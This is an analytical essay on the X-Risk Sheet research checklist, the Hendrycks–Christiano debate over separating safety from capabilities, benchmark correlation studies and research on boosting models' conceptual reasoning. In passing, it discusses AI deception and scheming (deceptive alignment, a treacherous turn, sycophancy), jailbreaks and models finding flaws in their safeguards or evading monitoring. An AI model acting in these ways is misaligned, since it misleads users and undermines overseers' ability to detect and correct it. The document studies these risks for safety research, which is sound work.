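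*Representation Engineering* (2023) studies how to read and change the internal representations of language models, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts such as honesty. Its sheet makes good use of the guide's risk equation. According to the sheet, reading a model's representations reduces people's exposure to its harmful goals, and controlling the representations reduces the hazard itself. The answer under red teaming is also thoughtful. The researchers worry that their results could make people less concerned about deceptive AI and so encourage companies or countries to race harder.

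They may have contributed to that problem in the same sheet. They write that "we now have traction on deceptive alignment", the pretense of shared goals that would precede a treacherous turn. As evidence, they say they can influence whether a model lies. This is relevant, but steering a model not known to be hiding anything is easier than catching one that conceals its goals and may resist detection. The form has a box for fragile results but no question about how far researchers' experiments are from the danger they describe.

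*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of how well models refuse harmful requests under attack, also has a sheet. So does *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which uses multiple-choice questions to measure how much hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks a model has. Researchers can also use WMDP to test "unlearning" methods, which aim to remove that knowledge. In the sheet, the WMDP team acknowledges that its questions might serve as a roadmap for malicious users and describes a process for screening out sensitive information. The team also notes that unlearning could remove knowledge people need for defense.

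Their claim about direct effects is broader than the rest of the paper supports. They say the work leaves fewer malicious actors with the skill and access to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. But on the page before the sheet, they explain that the approach is for models that users can reach only through a company's servers. If anyone can download a model, malicious users can "trivially" restore the removed knowledge. The sheet refers readers to other safeguards but doesn't repeat this limit, so someone who read only the sheet would get too favorable an impression.

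The critic could fault the WMDP team's answer on diffuse effects for relying on a long chain of causes. The team reasons that unlearning reduces cyberattacks, which add to economic turbulence and political instability, and that these may increase the risk of war between great powers and so of existential catastrophe. Each link is plausible, but with so many of them the final effect could be tiny, and the team doesn't estimate its size. The guide's systems view encourages researchers to consider such indirect influences but gives them no way to discard the negligible ones.

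This sheet and the one for *Representation Engineering* also omit the future scenario that question 4 asks for. Both teams instead reply in one sentence that their work "directly reduces" a type of existential risk. The forecasting and video sheets, both from 2022, at least sketch a scenario. These papers are too few to establish a decline, but one would expect such answers from researchers who have filled in a form several times and never had it sent back.

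### Prizes for risk analysis

Even without the form, researchers had a financial reason to write about existential risk in 2022. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers and, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, half was for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The organizers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

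The organizers called these awards "X-Risk Analysis Prizes", echoing the guide's title, but did not mention the form in their announcement. They asked entrants to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. The form has no such question, and although the walkthrough advises researchers to anticipate objections, they can complete all fifteen answers without discussing anyone else's reasoning. The prize also guaranteed that someone would read and compare the explanations, as Woodside had hoped funders would. But it created the pressure that worried the critic, because it gave researchers who saw no connection with existential risk a reason to find one.

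### Recommendations and evidence from industry

The form received one substantial endorsement from elsewhere. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews methods from other dangerous industries that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, could use to assess catastrophic risks. It recommends checklists, particularly existing ones, and gives the X-Risk Sheet as an example. The form had little competition, since the review found only a few checklists suitable for catastrophic risks from AI. The recommendation also doesn't show that any company adopted the form.

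The review describes the sheet as a way for researchers to decide whether to pursue a project, but researchers have mostly used it as an appendix to a finished paper. By then they have already created any capabilities externality, and they can only describe it or decline to publish. A team that filled in the sheet at the start could still choose a different method or plan the experiments needed to answer question 9.

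The review largely supports the critic's charge of box-ticking. Employees may find checklists burdensome and ignore them or apply them superficially. Checklists also tend to miss dangers that their designers did not foresee. Open-ended questions help with this but take more expertise to answer, so it is hard to make a form both simple and thorough. The X-Risk Sheet is meant to be both, combining simple boxes with difficult written questions, and nearly all the better answers in the seven papers are to the written questions.

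The review mentions two features that could make a checklist harder to treat as a formality. A company can attach rules to the answers, such as a requirement to consult management if a certain risk is present, or have a risk team review every completed form. The X-Risk Sheet has neither feature, and although Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that their guide would help "stakeholders and interested parties" to evaluate research, they wrote instructions only for the researchers who fill in the form. The review also advises companies to update their checklists as they find new risks. The last version of the guide predates all the later language-model papers with sheets.

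Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether the form changes what researchers do. The nearest evidence comes from *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, a study presented at the NeurIPS workshop. Rismani et al. (2022) interviewed 30 people working in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks from machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to two established methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a system could fail and work out the consequences. In system-theoretic process analysis, they map who or what controls each part of a system and look for control actions that could lead to harm, such as a flight crew failing to brake by hand when the automatic brakes are not working.

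The interviews suggested that both methods could give risk assessment a suitable structure, but Rismani et al. also found considerable difficulties in fitting them into the fast pace of the machine-learning industry. The X-Risk Sheet probably faces the same difficulties, since its users also work to deadlines and its authors share the systems view behind the second method. It is less clear that the sheet could give risk assessment a suitable structure. A colleague who looks at an engineer's map of controls may notice a missing connection, but would find much less to check in the sheet's claims about diffuse effects.

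The study is also limited as evidence about the form. The interviewees were reacting to methods new to their practice, not ones they had used for a year, and their concerns were social and ethical harms more than existential risk. A more direct and fairly easy test would be to have several researchers fill in the sheet independently for the same paper. Comparing their answers would show how much depends on the paper and how much on the researcher. The disagreement over box 7 suggests that much would depend on the researcher.

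## Can safety be separated from capabilities? Arguments and measurements

Questions 9 to 14 rest on the assumptions that researchers can distinguish safety from general capabilities and that safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities. In early 2023 Hendrycks defended both assumptions against Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's preferences. They were commenting online on an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress on capabilities had helped make AI systems safer, and vice versa.

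Christiano disagreed with part of this, arguing that getting to smart models sooner doesn't make anyone safer. Smarter models may better understand that people don't want to be harmed, but weak models wouldn't take over anyway. Christiano thought the relevant question was how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability. But Christiano agreed with Altman that safety and capabilities progress overlap. Robustness research and RLHF make models both safer and more useful, and a safety community that avoided all such work would give up realistic approaches in return for small delays.

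Hendrycks replied that many topics improve safety without improving general accuracy, including transparency, trojans, anomaly detection, honesty and most research on adversarial robustness. Christiano doubted this, particularly for robustness and honesty. He argued that companies hold back products because models are unreliable and confidently state falsehoods, so progress on either problem makes AI more valuable.

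Hendrycks answered that commercial value and general capability are different. He argued that even pure safety research could speed up investment a little, because buyers prefer safe systems. But so could any public discussion of existential risk, and he saw that as no reason to stop discussing it. General capabilities are narrower than commercial value and easier to measure. In computer vision, the main indicator is accuracy on ImageNet, which adversarial training lowers. Hendrycks said that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on to something else.

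This test is workable, but Hendrycks did not apply it consistently. When asked roughly what "general capabilities" meant, he gave the list from question 12, which includes helpfulness and executing clear instructions, both of which customers pay for. His main example of harm was also commercial. OpenAI's alignment team had used RLHF to make InstructGPT follow instructions, and Hendrycks argued that this brought ChatGPT forward, provoked Google and drew billions of dollars into the AI race. Most of that harm came from ChatGPT's popularity, which an accuracy test would not have predicted. Christiano blamed OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public, and noted that Anthropic had earlier trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without causing a stir.

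### The price of acceleration

Christiano also objected to judging research by its ratio of safety to capabilities, and proposed subtracting instead:

Score = safety gained − *X* × acceleration

Here *X* is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Christiano compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where a unit of either takes about the same labor to produce. The first project scores 1 and the second scores 10 − *X*, so the first is better only if *X* is greater than 9. But the first project has the higher ratio whatever the value of *X*, because dividing by zero acceleration makes its ratio infinite. This would be true even if it yielded only a hundredth of a unit of safety.

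Hendrycks accepted that the underlying goal was a better ratio, but argued that researchers should aim for minimal externalities when making decisions. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between what makes an act right and the procedure people should use to choose. A driver who stops at every red light will sometimes wait for no reason, but will do better than one who judges each junction individually while late for work. Safety researchers face competitive pressure and have reasons to think well of their own projects, so they are likely to judge those projects too generously.

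Suppose, for illustration, that *X* is 5. A project that really is (10, 1) scores 5, which is 4 more than the cautious (1, 0) project. But if researchers' enthusiasm led them to overestimate it and it is really (2, 1), it scores −3, which is 4 less than the cautious project. With these numbers, researchers should follow the cautious rule if more than half of the projects that look like (10, 1) are really (2, 1). Neither Christiano nor Hendrycks offered evidence on how often safety researchers overestimate their work by that much.

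Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities altogether, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The same number of extra people working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and much of the progress depends on computing power. A 1% speedup would shorten a decade of progress by about 36 days. Christiano called this a rough argument that facts about a particular case could override, but complained that nobody had produced even a rough calculation in favor of worrying about externalities.

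But an average can hide a few very damaging projects. Another participant suggested that safety researchers had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, such as Christiano's work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas had mattered much less than spending money on larger models. Christiano thought that, to the extent that people concerned about safety had sped up AI, they had done so mostly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which they expected to be a big advance in capabilities. That would make GPT-3 a poor example of an accidental side effect. InstructGPT is a better example, and if Hendrycks is right about its influence, it may have sped up AI more than hundreds of ordinary safety papers. Researchers would then do better to search for the rare dangerous project than to tick a box for every slight gain in efficiency.

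Christiano was more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build bigger models just to study those models' problems sooner, since most of that research could wait until such models existed anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika give much the same advice in the guide.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further than Christiano. An alignment tax is the performance developers give up to make a system safer, and a negative tax means that the safer system also performs better. The essay argues that, since developers will pursue more capable AI regardless, a technique that improves both safety and capabilities is probably better than one that doesn't affect capabilities. In the best case, the technique would eliminate existential risk and work so well that nobody could compete without it. Box 8, on competitive pressures, reflects similar reasoning. But this case assumes that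 the technique removes the risk. Competitors would be just as eager to adopt a technique that removed only a tenth of the risk if it made their models smarter, and they would then reach dangerous capabilities sooner with most of the risk remaining.

### What the measurements separate

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own measurement is the plot of image classifiers, on which a safety gain counts only if it puts a method above the trend. If detection usually improves by half a point for each point of accuracy, and a new method raises accuracy by 2 points and detection by 5, then 1 of those 5 points is what one would expect from the extra accuracy and the other 4 are a gain in safety at that level of capability. In general:

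Gain above trend = change in safety − *b* × change in capabilities

where *b* is the slope of the trend. This looks like Christiano's formula, but *b* and *X* do different jobs. The slope removes safety improvements that would have come with greater capability anyway, and researchers can estimate it from existing models. *X* is a charge for making capabilities arrive sooner, and it depends on how much the world would gain from extra time. A method can be well above the trend and still not be worth its acceleration. The plot does answer the question Christiano thought relevant, about safety at a given level of capability.

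Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a much larger study of language models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. They started with the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on 14 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. Base models have had only their initial training, whereas developers have trained chat models further to follow instructions.

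Ren and colleagues combined 14 benchmark scores into one, giving more weight to benchmarks that tend to rise and fall with the others. They standardized the scores, calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and used the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix as the weights. Its eigenvalue, divided by the number of benchmarks, gives the share of variation that the combined score explains. With just two benchmarks correlated at 0.8, for instance, the weights would be equal, the eigenvalue would be 1.8 and the share would be 90%. For the 14 benchmarks, the share was 72% among base models and 71% among chat models. The combined score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

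Ren and colleagues then correlated this capabilities score with results on safety benchmarks. A positive figure means that more capable models do better on the safety test, and a negative one means that they do worse. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common falsehoods | 0.83 |
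| ETHICS | Understanding moral concepts | 0.80 |
| AdvDemonstration | Resisting misleading examples | 0.75 |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 0.55 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Seeking less power in text games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.87 |

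The results support Hendrycks's claim that safety can be separated from capabilities, but not the confident list of topics where this is possible. Adversarial robustness was on that list, but scores on three benchmarks that use fixed sets of misleading inputs had correlations with capabilities between 0.58 and 0.75. Robustness to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, did not improve with capabilities in the same way. TruthfulQA hardly differs from a capability test, which fits Hendrycks's view that truthfulness is too broad a goal, though leaked test questions might also explain its correlation. The study, which Hendrycks co-wrote, also reflects poorly on ETHICS, an earlier benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues.

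The design of a test can make a negative correlation between safety scores and general capabilities almost inevitable. Models score well on WMDP by not knowing dangerous biology, and a model with more general knowledge will usually know more dangerous biology too. WMDP is therefore a reasonable target for safety research, because scaling alone won't solve the problem, but the correlation is little help in judging whether a particular way of removing the knowledge damages the rest of the model.

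Further training can change the relationship between capabilities and safety in either direction. The correlation between capabilities and refusing to help with cyberattacks was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models. On another part of the same benchmark, which checks whether models write secure code on request, the correlation fell from −0.43 to −0.90. So the same capability gain may help or hurt safety, depending on how developers have trained the model and what they test.

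Ren and colleagues draw two recommendations from this. Researchers should spend more time on safety benchmarks with low correlations, since scaling current methods won't solve those problems. They should also look for methods that increase the correlation, so that safety improves as models grow. These recommendations are consistent if read as a sequence: researchers first pick a problem that scaling doesn't solve, then find a method that allows scaling to solve it.

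The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with question 14, though. Researchers tick that box if safety improves along with advances in capabilities, which is what Ren and colleagues want new methods to achieve. They cite RLHF as a success, crediting it with making toxic output fall as models scale. A year earlier, Hendrycks had blamed an RLHF project for hastening existential risks. Both judgments could be right, but someone who filled in the form for RLHF would have to report its main safety benefit as a warning sign.

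These correlations are also easy to overinterpret. Rank correlation measures how similarly models rank on safety and capabilities, not how much their scores improve. If safety scores rose only from 50.1% to 50.3% as models became much more capable, the correlation could be 1 even though safety had barely improved. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation may not be enough to fully achieve a safety property, and that a low one may only mean that a dataset is too small or badly made. With 22 chat models, some derived from the same original models, a correlation below about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Companies that build the most capable chat models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case part of a positive correlation would be due to that spending.

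Most importantly for the form, a correlation across models describes a benchmark, not the effect of one paper's method. A method could improve a model's score on AdvDemonstration without changing its general abilities, even though the two usually rise together. Another could reduce sycophancy but also make the model much better at planning. To answer question 9, researchers need to test the same model with and without their method, on both the safety benchmark and capability tests. The 2024 study would give them a good capability measure and a trend to compare against. The study can't measure effects on other researchers or on investment, which Hendrycks worried about in the case of InstructGPT.

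### Making models better at alignment research

By 2026 some safety researchers were deliberately trying to improve selected capabilities. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that once AI can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, its output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Much would then depend on whether models could do this work before they acquired dangerous capabilities. The team, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, focused on conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as how to govern advanced AI. This skill tends to lag because developers train models most effectively where they can check the answers.

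The index combines three tests. The largest, with 60% of the weight, measures how closely models agree with experts about the quality of 1,461 arguments on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Another tests for inconsistent beliefs, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of a model's own behavior or dealings with copies of itself. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of an estimated practical maximum of 91. The maximum is below 100 because the experts disagree about some arguments.

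Read literally, the form raises several concerns about this research. Reasoning, planning and researching are all on question 12's list, and box 14 applies because the safety benefit comes from a more capable model. In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a mentor profile for the MATS research fellowship, Oesterheld grants that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some forecasting, also cause AI risk. The aim is to improve skills that ordinary commercial training will neglect or even damage, for example by teaching models to flatter users.

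The index gives mixed evidence that this is possible. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, so it doesn't only measure general ability. But scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the largest test to start to saturate around August 2027. If companies are already improving the skill this quickly, special training might only bring the gains sooner. That could still matter if models are about to start doing most alignment research. Correlating index scores with general capabilities, the kind of check Ren and colleagues recommend, would help show how much special training could add.

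Critics objected that much the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and capabilities research. An AI that handles messy, unverifiable questions well should also be better at choosing research directions or designing new model architectures. One critic pointed to the instruction "let's think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from models and helped inspire reasoning models. Any resulting speedup in capabilities would leave less time for work that smarter AI can't speed up, such as persuading legislators or campaigning for a pause. The critic also doubted that weak reasoning was the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI, because people would first have to trust the AI.

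A defender of the research answered that companies already put so much effort into general skills that a small outside team would add little to them, but it might add a lot to a neglected skill. The critic thought this too convenient, since it seemed to require that philosophy was easy to improve, overlapped with general reasoning, and yet offered no easy gains in general reasoning. The defender replied with an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it any better at debating ethics in English, even though the two tasks share most of their skills. The analogy shows that the three claims are compatible, but not that philosophy is like Ainu. Learning to spot bad arguments about consciousness seems more likely to help a model with other subjects than learning new vocabulary does.

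The defender considered a different side effect more serious. Companies have no commercial reason to teach models some of the skills that would help an AI take control, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it, so a small team could accidentally improve those skills substantially. In November 2026, *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) made this its main argument against the research. According to williawa, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own. Strengthening it could produce coherent, misaligned agents earlier, before people had got as much useful work as possible out of less dangerous systems. The researchers williawa was answering had also called this "a much more important downside than the effect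 on timelines", but expected stronger conceptual reasoning to help safety more than scheming.

If williawa is right, a model could become more dangerous while its general capabilities score barely changed. Boxes 11 to 14 are a poor guide to that danger because they cover how broad and popular a skill is, not what a misaligned system could do with it. The red-teaming question is more useful because it covers hastening existential risks as well as general capabilities. A developer could get better evidence by training two copies of the same model, giving only one extra practice in conceptual reasoning, and comparing them on alignment research, ordinary AI research and attempts to evade monitoring.
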